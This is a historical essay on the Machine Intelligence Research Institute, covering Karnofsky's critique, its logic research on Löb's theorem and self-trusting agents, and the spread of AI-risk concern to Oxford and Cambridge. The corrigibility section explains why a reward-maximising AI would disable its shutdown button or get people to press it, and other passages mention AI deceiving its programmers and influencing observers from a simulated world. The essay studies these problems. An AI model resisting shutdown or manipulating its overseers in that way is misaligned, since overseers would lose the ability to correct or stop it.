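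This makes the argument harder to refute and the institute harder to judge. Karnofsky pointed out that a group with a narrow task can promise definite results and let donors check them. Donors to a group with a broader mission have to rely more on the general quality of its people, and he did not think the institute had shown enough of it.

### The organisation

Much of the critique was about the institute's record. Karnofsky thought that people who claimed special insight into rational thinking should have achieved more. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, enjoyed them and agreed with nearly everything in them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't prove that the writer can play. He also suspected that the institute explained away disagreement by assuming that other people were less rational.

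He did not count Peter Thiel's money or Ray Kurzweil's appearances at the Summit as endorsements of Friendly AI, because neither man seemed to share the institute's views on it. Tallinn had offered a better example when he reported that Moshe Looks, the lead developer of general AI at Google, had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even though it was annoying to admit that Yudkowsky was right.

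Muehlhauser accepted many of these complaints:

| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's answer |
|---|---|
| Its arguments are vague | Agreed that they often were |
| It has few impressive endorsements | Generally agreed, and said it had not tried hard to get them |
| It avoids outside tests of its ability | Agreed that such tests were useful, but thought commercial products would distract it |
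| It overrates its own rationality | Agreed that staff often had, though they were probably more rational than most people |
| Staff spend too little time on AI theory | Said it first had to find donors and potential researchers |
| It let a contractor steal from it | Accepted the concern and said several people now checked the accounts |

The institute replied in the comments that its board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft and had decided to report it anyway. The institute still had no independent audit, and Muehlhauser was interviewing bookkeepers to make the records good enough for one.

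Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed in public about why the institute had been badly run. Yudkowsky wrote that the recent improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser answered that many had cost almost nothing. For example, he had written the institute's list of research problems in 16 hours, and he said a beginner's guide to running non-profits covered the donor database, the strategic plan and the checks on the bank accounts. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody at the institute had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself and had relied on others, who had not succeeded either.

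This exchange supports Karnofsky's view that lack of money had not been the main problem. It supports his advice to withhold donations less strongly, since Muehlhauser was already fixing what could be fixed cheaply and now needed money to pay researchers. Karnofsky suggested that people who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund for future projects instead. Most donors evidently ignored him, since the institute's income was more than a third higher in 2012 than in 2011, even without proceeds from asset sales.

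He also rejected the argument that the stakes were high enough for even a tiny chance of success to justify a donation. Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too, and thought people should support the institute only if its arguments and work were good.

### What the criticism changed

Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. Muehlhauser authorised three, with 13,940 words between them: Yudkowsky's answer on tool AI, his own longer reply, and a list of reforms since September 2011 that he had posted under the critique. The list and the strategic plan of August 2011 show how much had started before Karnofsky wrote:

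| Period | Changes |
|---|---|
| August 2011 plan | More publications; visits to universities; recruiting through mathematics and programming contests |
| September 2011 to May 2012 | Monthly progress reports; a list of research problems; a donor database; closer control of staff, projects and bank accounts; a plain-language introduction to AI risk; a new website, nearly finished |
| After May 2012 | Published answers on tool AI; the first mathematics workshop; the sale of the Summit; the change of name |

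Most of the administrative reforms came before Karnofsky's 2012 critique. He may have encouraged some of them, since he had raised endorsements and outside tests with the staff six months before the plan appeared. The clearest direct result of the critique was that the institute finally wrote down its case against relying on tool AI. The later focus on mathematics addressed his complaint about how staff spent their time, but in 2011 the institute had already planned to look for mathematicians.

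Muehlhauser said only that the institute, which had hoped to build the first superintelligence, was reaching a "basic" level of organisational function.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

Even in 2012 Karnofsky thought that reducing existential risk was a promising cause for donors, and he kept talking to the institute. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), he asked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky who was doing what. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. In another conversation a few months later, Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophes generally and saw no need for a sharp line between those that end humanity and those that don't (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

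In September 2016 Holden Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, including the danger from advanced AI. He had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying about it, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. As he got to know the field, he stopped believing such reasons existed. Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell's work, later funded the institute.

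His change of mind does not mean that he was wrong about the institute in 2012, because he could believe the danger was serious and still think the institute had argued for it badly.

The AI systems of the 2020s give some support to both sides of the tool dispute. The chatbots that companies first sold to the public were fairly close to what Karnofsky expected. They answered questions and left people to decide what to do, and nobody had to complete a theory of Friendliness before using them. Companies then built agents by running the same kind of model in a loop, in which the model proposes a step, another program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. These agents now write and run software and use websites with little supervision.

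That loop is essentially Tallinn's master program, and it was as easy to add as Tallinn had said. Karnofsky had expected mainly reckless people seeking power to add it, but ordinary demand for software that finishes a job was enough. He was also too hopeful about transparency. A large neural network contains no list of options and scores that users can inspect, and researchers still struggle to explain why it gives a particular answer, much as Yudkowsky had warned about AIXI.

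Today's agents do not have the explicit utility function that the institute expected a general AI to have. Their developers train them on human writing and judgements, and the same training often makes them both more capable and more helpful, as Karnofsky had suggested might happen. Tool AI was a good guess about how general systems would start, but people went on to use them as agents. By 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was arguing for tool AI and a ban on "executive AI", which would make mandatory what Karnofsky had hoped would be the default.

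## The turn to mathematics and what came of it

From 11 to 18 November 2012, Yudkowsky worked on a problem in mathematical logic with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google (MIRI, 2013). They wanted to know how a machine that relies on proofs could approve a more capable successor that relies on the same kind of proofs. The institute later called this meeting its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection.

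### Why the institute chose formal problems

Muehlhauser had been director for a year, and he soon reorganised the institute around this kind of work. When Singularity University bought the Summit in December, the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations. Researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, so the institute picked a very general one. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) promised "a singular focus on research", now that CFAR had taken over the teaching. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), most of the money from the Summit went into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers.

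The institute modelled its approach on the study of causation. Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether people could learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* proposed to take Friendly AI through the same stages.

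Coherent extrapolated volition was still at the first stage, because nobody could write down the process that extrapolates a mind. Researchers have more to work with when a problem is formal. Outsiders can check a proof for mistakes, so mathematics also offered the kind of outside test that Karnofsky had asked for. Logicians could work on formal problems without first accepting the institute's view of the future.

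The essay also warned that people often leave something out when they turn philosophy into mathematics. Its example was Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting what one will observe next. The method uses every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some sophisticated thinkers had called it a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience. The institute disagreed, partly because the method places the predictor outside the world it predicts.

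Eight people, including Stuart Armstrong from Oxford and Benja (later Benya) Fallenstein from the University of Vienna, joined the original four for another workshop in April 2013. Of the 11 people whom MIRI (2013) listed for a September workshop on decision theory, only Yudkowsky worked for the institute. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explains that results had been slow to appear in writing, so the participants in December tried drafting theirs during the workshop and produced seven short papers.

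### A machine that can't vouch for its own proofs

Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose goals would survive self-improvement. In the simplest formal version of this problem, a parent program can build a child program. The parent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, meaning that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. The child follows the same rule with the same T.

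Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called such agents "tiling" because each one approves another like itself, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. They also required that the parent should not have to predict everything the child will do, because a child it could predict that fully would be no more intelligent than the parent. They named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge.

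The parent therefore has to reason in general terms:

- The child will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
- If T proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
- So whatever the child does will be safe.

The parent can't prove the second step, even though it looks harmless. The parent needs T to prove □φ → φ, where φ is any statement, such as "this action is safe", and □φ means "T proves φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

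His proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L says, "If T proves L, then φ." The proof also relies on some ordinary facts about formal systems. Whatever T proves, T can also prove that it proves. If T proves an implication and its first half, it proves the second half. T can verify both of these facts about itself. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T can then reason as follows:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the way L is constructed.
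2. □L → □(□L → φ), because if T proves L, it also proves what L says.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by splitting up the implication in step 2.
4. □L → □□L, because T can prove that it proves L.
5. □L → □φ, from steps 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from step 5 and the supposition.
7. L, because step 6 is exactly what L says.
8. □L, because T has now proved L.
9. φ, from steps 6 and 8.

This argument works for any φ, so if T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it would also prove every φ, including "0 = 1" and "every action is safe". A consistent parent can rely on the child's proof that an action is safe only if the parent can also prove that the action is safe. But then the parent has to check each of the child's actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. The institute called this the Löbian obstacle.

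One way around it is to give the child a weaker system. Adding to T the rule that whatever T proves is true gives a stronger system, T+1, which can prove that T is reliable but not that T+1 is. Repeating the step gives T+2, which can prove that T+1 is reliable. A parent that uses T+100 can therefore build a child that uses T+99, and so on for a hundred generations, until the levels run out. Starting from an infinite level doesn't help, because every descent from it ends after finitely many steps. Each generation is also worse at mathematics than the last, since T+1 can prove theorems that T can't, so the scheme is a poor model of self-improvement.

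Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep the strength from falling below T, both with odd side effects. The first uses an endless series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which assumes that whatever the next one proves is true. The plain version of this series is inconsistent, because T₀ can shift all its proofs up by one level and so prove its own consistency. They therefore let Tₙ rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger system, such as the set theory that mathematicians normally use.

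As far as anyone knows, the condition holds for every n, so the chain never breaks. But T₀ can't prove that it holds for every n, and this prevents the shift. As a side effect, T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, which would mean that standard set theory contains a contradiction. A machine that relied on T₀ would be certain of this contradiction, and few people would want to entrust the future to it.

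Their second method uses an unknown number k. The system may rely on its own proofs only while k is above zero, and it must then replace k with k − 1 in whatever it has proved. If the child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for at least k − 1. The system is consistent however large k is, so people outside it know that the chain can be as long as they like. The agent has no information about how large k is or what it measures. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both methods as technical demonstrations, not as ways for a real agent to think.

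Nik Weaver, a mathematician outside the institute, soon published a paper that built on the result, using a different notion of when a system may assert a statement. *Creating Friendly AI* could not have been extended in this way.

### Probabilities instead of certainty

The participants in the first workshop also tried replacing proof with probability. They started from a related limit that the logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s, which is that a consistent language rich enough to describe arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, it could also express "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true.

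Christiano thought that a language might still be able to describe its own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner gives to the sentence φ, and let the reasoner's language include sentences about P itself. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proposed this rule, for any fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

For example, if the reasoner gives φ a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that its probability for φ is in that range. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

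An example is the sentence G, "The probability you give this sentence is below 0.3." If the reasoner gives G a probability of 0.1, the rule makes the reasoner certain that this probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2. It is then certain that G is true, and should have given G a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.5, the same reasoning makes it certain that G is false. The only value left is exactly 0.3. The rule lets the reasoner be sure that the probability lies within any range around 0.3, such as 0.2999 to 0.3001, but never that it is exactly 0.3. The reasoner can therefore give a 30 per cent chance to the probability being slightly below 0.3, as G states, without contradiction.

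Christiano brought the idea to the workshop. The group spent most of the week proving that one version after another either could not work or would not help a machine modify itself. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that survived. The published draft then received the kind of scrutiny that the institute's earlier theories rarely had. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote about it twice. A reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated, and Christiano traced the fault to a missing prime mark, though the proof itself established the stronger result. In October 2013 Christiano presented the work at a logic event at Harvard, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

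The theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, and nobody had used it to build even a model of a self-modifying agent. Its authors acknowledged these limits. Gary Drescher, who later attended the September workshop, found a difficulty for any agent that uses such probabilities to make decisions. He described a choice between getting 5 for certain and a 0.9 probability of getting 10, which is worth 9 on average. The rule allows the agent to be certain that it will take the 5, and then hardly limits what it believes about the other option, so the agent may take the 5 for a bad reason.

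Later work was also discouraging, because many of the obstacles from logic turned up again in early probabilistic systems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall that Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, although he had no positive result. They sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. The obstacle from Löb's theorem may have come partly from the decision to model an AI as a theorem prover.

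### Programs that prove each other cooperative

The institute also used Löb's theorem to reach an elegant result about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

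Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. An obvious design cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but it will defect against a copy in which somebody has renamed a variable. Bárász, Christiano, Herreshoff, Yudkowsky and others studied a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

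It isn't obvious what happens when two such programs meet, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Let A mean "the first program cooperates" and B mean "the second program cooperates". Their rules are:

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A

Suppose T proves that both cooperate. Then it proves B, so the first program cooperates, and it proves A, so the second does too. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves:

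□(A and B) → (A and B)

This has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves φ, the statement that both programs cooperate. Each program finds its proof and cooperates. The same theorem that prevents a parent program from proving that its child's reasoning is sound allows these two programs to cooperate without communicating.

Nobody can exploit such a program as long as T proves only true statements, because it never cooperates with an opponent that will defect. But against a program that cooperates with everybody, it finds a proof of cooperation and cooperates, getting 2 when it could have defected and got 3. The programs also need enough time and memory to search through proofs, though a later version of Löb's theorem covers programs with limited resources. The institute thought this work had formalized most of Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality", which is cooperation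 between players who know they reason alike. The researchers also wrote a working implementation, but using it on today's AI systems would require proving how a large neural network will behave, which nobody knows how to do.

### The technical agenda

Nate Soares was an engineer at Google in 2013 when he taught himself this material and posted explanations of the institute's papers on LessWrong. He joined the institute as a researcher in 2014 and was running it a year later.

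Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the institute's list of problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They no longer centred the list on the word "Friendly", and they called an AI "aligned" if it is more intelligent than people and reliably pursues beneficial goals. They chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few other people were studying, and that mattered for making an AI safe rather than merely capable. They also preferred problems that people could not safely leave to an AI. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to work out how to stop AIs from deceiving them.

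| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? |
| Decision theory | What would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do? |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical claim that it has not had time to prove? |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent justify relying on a successor more intelligent than itself? |
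| Error tolerance | How can an agent allow for the possibility that its designers made mistakes? |
| Value specification | How can an agent learn what people value? |

The first topic includes the problem of identifying what a goal refers to in an AI's model of the world. Suppose the goal is to make as much diamond as possible, which is much less vague than most human goals, and the designers define diamond by the arrangement of its carbon atoms. If the AI later adopts a theory of physics without atoms, it can pursue the goal only if somebody has told it how to recognise diamond in the new theory. Peter de Blanc, the former visiting fellow, had studied a small version of this problem in 2011.

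In decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein used a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a perfect copy of it. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, so both defect. An agent that recognised the connection would cooperate, since its copy must do the same. But nobody had a general account of what counts as a copy. The other program might be written in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, an agent that takes its own choice as a sign of the other's expects 0.98 × 2, or 1.96, from cooperating, and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3, or 1.04, from defecting. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way when its choice has no effect on the other player.

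Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing alone would not make a highly capable system safe. In an experiment published in 2002, Bird and Layzell had used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out those computers could not have revealed this solution. A superintelligence might find many such unexpected solutions, including some that would be fatal.

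They wanted a precise description of the task before anyone had a practical way to do it, and gave computer chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that looks ahead through every possible continuation. Nobody could ever run such a program, but it showed people what practical chess programs were meant to approximate.

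### An AI that lets people switch it off

In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined error tolerance with a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted the AI to do its normal work until somebody pressed the button, and then to shut down. It should never prevent anyone from pressing the button or cause anyone to press it, and any successors it built should behave the same way.

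Simple rewards don't achieve this. Suppose the AI expects 10 units of value from its normal work and gets 1 unit for shutting down after somebody presses the button. If there is an even chance that somebody will press it, the AI expects 5.5 units. Disabling the button raises that to 10, so the AI has a reason to disable it. Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 gives the AI a reason to get somebody to press the button instead.

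Armstrong had suggested compensating the AI exactly for what it loses. It would then expect 10 units whether or not anyone pressed the button, so it would have no reason to interfere. But it also wouldn't care whether the button worked. It would take the button's cable if using it somewhere else gained 0.1 units, and it would have no reason to give its successors a shutdown button. The paper concluded that none of the proposals it considered met all the requirements.

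This failure was more useful than the cancellation of Flare, because another researcher could read the requirements, see which one each proposal violated and try something else. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001 that an AI unsure of its goals would welcome correction. Soares and Fallenstein now argued that such an AI would still resist changes to its method of handling that uncertainty. If the method was wrong, the AI's makers would again have a flawed AI that resisted correction.

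### Logical induction and Open Philanthropy's review

In September 2016 the institute published *Logical Induction*, which many people consider its best mathematical result. The paper, by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, addresses the third topic in the table. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, but a real reasoner may have a complete definition of π and still not know its trillionth digit.

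The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market. For each mathematical claim, traders can buy a share that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money. If the reasoner kept giving each new digit of π a 50 per cent probability of being a 7, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting against it. The prices therefore have to move towards 10 cents, unless there is a pattern in the digits that a fast method can find.

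Many of the properties people want from a reasoner follow from this one condition. An inductor's probabilities become consistent over time, often long before it can find the proofs, and it learns to describe its own beliefs accurately. The 2013 theorem had shown only that suitable probabilities exist, but this paper included an algorithm. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the guarantees apply in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be. An inductor also assigns probabilities without deciding what to do.

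Donors were judging the programme at the same time. Open Philanthropy found the institute's work especially hard to evaluate, so it asked the institute to name five of its best papers or results from 2015 and 2016. Outside academics reviewed them, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers discussed them at length, and one person spent about a hundred hours on the material. The advisers included Dario Amodei, who had doubted in 2011 that anyone knew enough to avert the danger from AI, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had attended the April 2013 workshop. Muehlhauser had moved to GiveWell in 2015 and worked with the same donors, so Open Philanthropy had people who understood the institute.

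Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. Its technical advisers thought the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. They also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. By 2016 there were more alternatives than Karnofsky had in 2012, partly because a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico had brought more academics into the field. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley.

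The funder made the grant anyway, partly because the institute had done early work in describing the problem and its research might improve. MIRI (2016) called the half-million dollars its largest grant to date and expected to double its research team with this and other donations.

The institute's staff replied that reviewers had misunderstood the purpose of some of the papers. They said two of the papers described easy approaches to logical uncertainty that had proved hard to combine, and that separating the two ideas had helped lead to logical induction. That is a reasonable account of how research often works, but the institute had chosen the papers itself, and reviewers can't give much credit for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

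A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher whom its advisers respected had reviewed logical induction very favourably. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, though it still saw much the same advantages and disadvantages in funding the institute. By July 2022 it had given the institute more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

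### Was the mathematics too far from real machines?

The advisers' point about deep learning was the most serious objection to the programme. A neural network doesn't search for proofs before it acts, and its developers train it with examples and rewards instead of writing down its goals. A theorem about when one formal system can verify another doesn't help them choose which examples to use. Legg had already warned in 2008 against working on safe goals without a concrete design.

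Soares defended the method in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay for the institute's 2015 fundraiser. He argued that people do not yet understand a task if they could not write a program for it even with unlimited computing power. With that much power, a programmer could write a perfect chess program by following Shannon's description. But nobody could write a program that fills the world with diamond, let alone one that does what people value, because nobody knows what the program should compute. Soares argued that better hardware or training would let people build something powerful without resolving that confusion.

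The institute had a separate argument for demanding something close to proof. An AI might modify itself a very large number of times. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the goals would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million changes and practically no chance of surviving a billion. People do not reach one-in-a-million confidence by ordinary judgement, and engineers do use formal proofs for software such as autopilots. A critic can answer that an AI doesn't have to change itself a billion times, and that it could test each new version and keep the old one. How well that works depends on whether testing would reveal the corrupted goals, which was the point of the story about the oscillator.

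Some supporters defended the programme as basic science. Michael Faraday studied electricity and Alan Turing studied computation before anyone knew what the results would be good for. But basic science often takes decades, and the institute described its subject as philosophy with a deadline. Five years after the agenda, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still surveyed obstacles to describing an agent that is part of its own environment. The survey was informal because most of the problems had not yet been formulated mathematically.

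The chess analogy also works less well than Soares and Fallenstein hoped. Engineers used Shannon's description to build a chess program, but they built language models without any comparable theory of general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein had noted that practice often comes before theory, and argued that this would be dangerous in the case of general intelligence. The institute may have been right about the danger. If so, it needed to finish the theory first or persuade other people to wait, and in 2014 it had a plan only for finishing the theory.

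Some of the problems depended on the mathematics more than others. The Löbian obstacle matters most for a machine that reasons by formal proof, while the shutdown problem arises for any system that pursues a goal, however it is built. People can test whether a trained model interferes with its own shutdown without understanding how it reasons. A design for a safe shutdown button might still come from a theorem, but researchers could work on the problem without knowing Löb's theorem.

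### Secrecy, then public warnings

From 2017 the institute put more effort into a new line of research alongside agent foundations. Soares explained in November 2018 that it wanted to find ways to build AI systems that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to today's deep learning. It hired programmers as well as mathematicians, and announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to publish them.

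The institute gave two main reasons for this policy. An idea that made AI easier to understand might also make it easier to build, and the institute didn't want to help less careful developers. It also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry whether each idea was safe to share. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described part of his job as "nondisclosed-by-default technical research" involving mathematics and programming. The rest included interviewing engineers and teaching at workshops on AI risk.

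Secrecy made sense if the results were powerful, but the institute had turned to mathematics because outsiders could check it, and secrecy removed much of that advantage. Baez and the readers who checked the 2013 draft could do so because they had access to it. Outsiders now had to rely on the institute's opinion of its progress, as donors had before 2012.

In December 2020 the institute reported that its newer research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep their main efforts there. Some of its staff left or moved to other projects, while the smaller group working on agent foundations continued. It is unclear from the published record how close the private research came to succeeding, or whether outside critics would have found the problems earlier.

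The institute had no comparable programme to put in its place. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone, and in a March 2023 article in *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In January 2024, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the institute made this change of direction official, ranking policy first, communication with the public second and technical research third. It said that alignment research had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year its remaining agent foundations researchers left to continue their work independently.

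This was a bigger change than the one in 2013, when Muehlhauser gave up public outreach so that the institute could concentrate on research. His successors had not changed their minds about the danger, but they dropped most of the research in favour of outreach.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Much of its argument rests on companies training AI systems instead of designing them, which raises the same problem as Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard about smiling faces. The argument doesn't depend on formal logic or on an AI that uses proofs to rewrite its own code, so it has carried over to neural networks better than the institute's solutions did. It still relies on the claim that only a small share of possible goals are the right ones, and critics still object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a serious possibility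 as nearly certain.

The institute also set up a technical governance team, whose research agenda of May 2025 compared several ways governments might handle advanced AI. The team favoured an international agreement to halt dangerous development, and listed questions this would raise, such as how to track the specialised chips that AI needs and how countries could verify each other's compliance. In 1999 Yudkowsky had dismissed attempts to suppress a dangerous technology, but he and the institute now hoped that governments could suppress advanced AI.

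## How universities, donors and AI companies took up the concern

By 2024, when the institute put policy and public warnings ahead of research, far more people were working on AI safety elsewhere than it had ever employed. Universities, donors and companies had taken up the subject over about twenty years. These were the main steps up to 2015:

| Date | Step | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School |
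| 2008–2009 | Panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman | No research fund |
| December 2009 | Third edition of the standard AI textbook | Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig | — |
| 2010 | *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* | David Chalmers | — |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | First money from Tallinn |
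| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | — |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico meeting and open letter | Future of Life Institute | $10 million from Elon Musk |

Some of these people got the idea from the institute, some already had it, and some wanted to calm the fears it was spreading.

### Oxford and the AI profession

Bostrom was already concerned about the risk from AI, and had argued with Yudkowsky about the morality of machines in 1998, before the Singularity Institute existed. At Oxford he could hire philosophers and scientists to work on a subject that had no department of its own. AI was only one of his group's interests, and much of its early work was on human enhancement.

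The two organisations soon grew close. Bostrom advised the institute, and his group sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences. They exchanged ideas, so it is often impossible to say which organisation deserves credit for what came later.

In July 2008 the Oxford group held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked the participants how likely various disasters were to wipe out humanity before 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, the same as for nanotechnological weapons, and 19 per cent for all causes together. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely on the figures.

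AI researchers were far less worried. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, was president of the AAAI, their main professional body. He and Selman brought together a panel of about two dozen leading researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable about these prospects. But it also thought that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable for avoiding unexpected behaviour.

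Nobody from the institute sat on the panel. The institute probably influenced it only by being among those the researchers wanted to answer, since they thought futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt too much on radical outcomes. The panel's short report gave conclusions with little of the reasoning behind them, which may help explain why Karnofsky at first assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying.

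Russell and Norvig's textbook has a more direct link to the institute. Its third edition listed the end of the human race as one of six possible risks of AI. It summarised Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, including his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start but recognise that their design might be flawed. It also cited Omohundro on why even a chess program might need safeguards. Norvig had spoken at the institute's Summit in 2007.

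But Russell's interest was older than the institute. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded. The institute and its allies gave him more precise arguments to cite, but these arguments took up only a small part of a book of more than 1,000 pages.

### Chalmers and Cambridge

Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness. He acknowledged in his paper that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit had spurred him to think further about the Singularity, though he had been interested in such ideas since his student days. He set out Good's argument in three steps:

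1. Unless something prevents it, people will create human-level AI before long.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than people will follow soon after.
3. If it does, superintelligence will follow soon after that.

His timescales were loose. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for the second. The third depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after n generations the intelligence of the latest system is:

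1.1ⁿ × the starting level

If each generation of AI were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would reach about 11 times the starting level after 25 generations and about 13,800 times after 100. The ratio r of each gain to the one before, which was central to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, would be 1.1. Chalmers stated this assumption of proportional gains, which Good had left unstated, and admitted that it might fail, for example if intelligence became harder to increase at higher levels. He thought people were more likely to prevent superintelligence by choosing not to build it than to run into a technical limit.

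Chalmers also considered keeping an AI in a simulated world until its makers knew it was safe. He pointed out that a simulated world would be useless if no information escaped, because nobody could observe it. Once people observed it, the AI might be able to influence them, as Vinge had feared.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper and then 26 responses, from both sceptics and supporters. Philosophers could now debate the subject in an ordinary academic journal, without reading the institute's blogs or joining its community. The debate had a documented origin in a conference that critics considered a distraction from research.

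The Cambridge centre grew out of a conversation between Price and Tallinn, who met at a conference in Copenhagen in 2011. Price was a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge. In a taxi, Tallinn told him that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price found this striking from someone who knew the software industry so well. He brought Tallinn together with Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and the three announced the centre in 2012.

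Tallinn, who had learned of the problem from the institute, gave the Cambridge centre a direct and well-documented link to it. But the centre also studied engineered diseases, climate change and other dangers, and it took several years to build up a research staff. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a large British research charity with no connection to the institute, awarded £10 million for a second Cambridge-led centre, which Price directed, on the future of intelligence.

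### From a bestseller to a research budget

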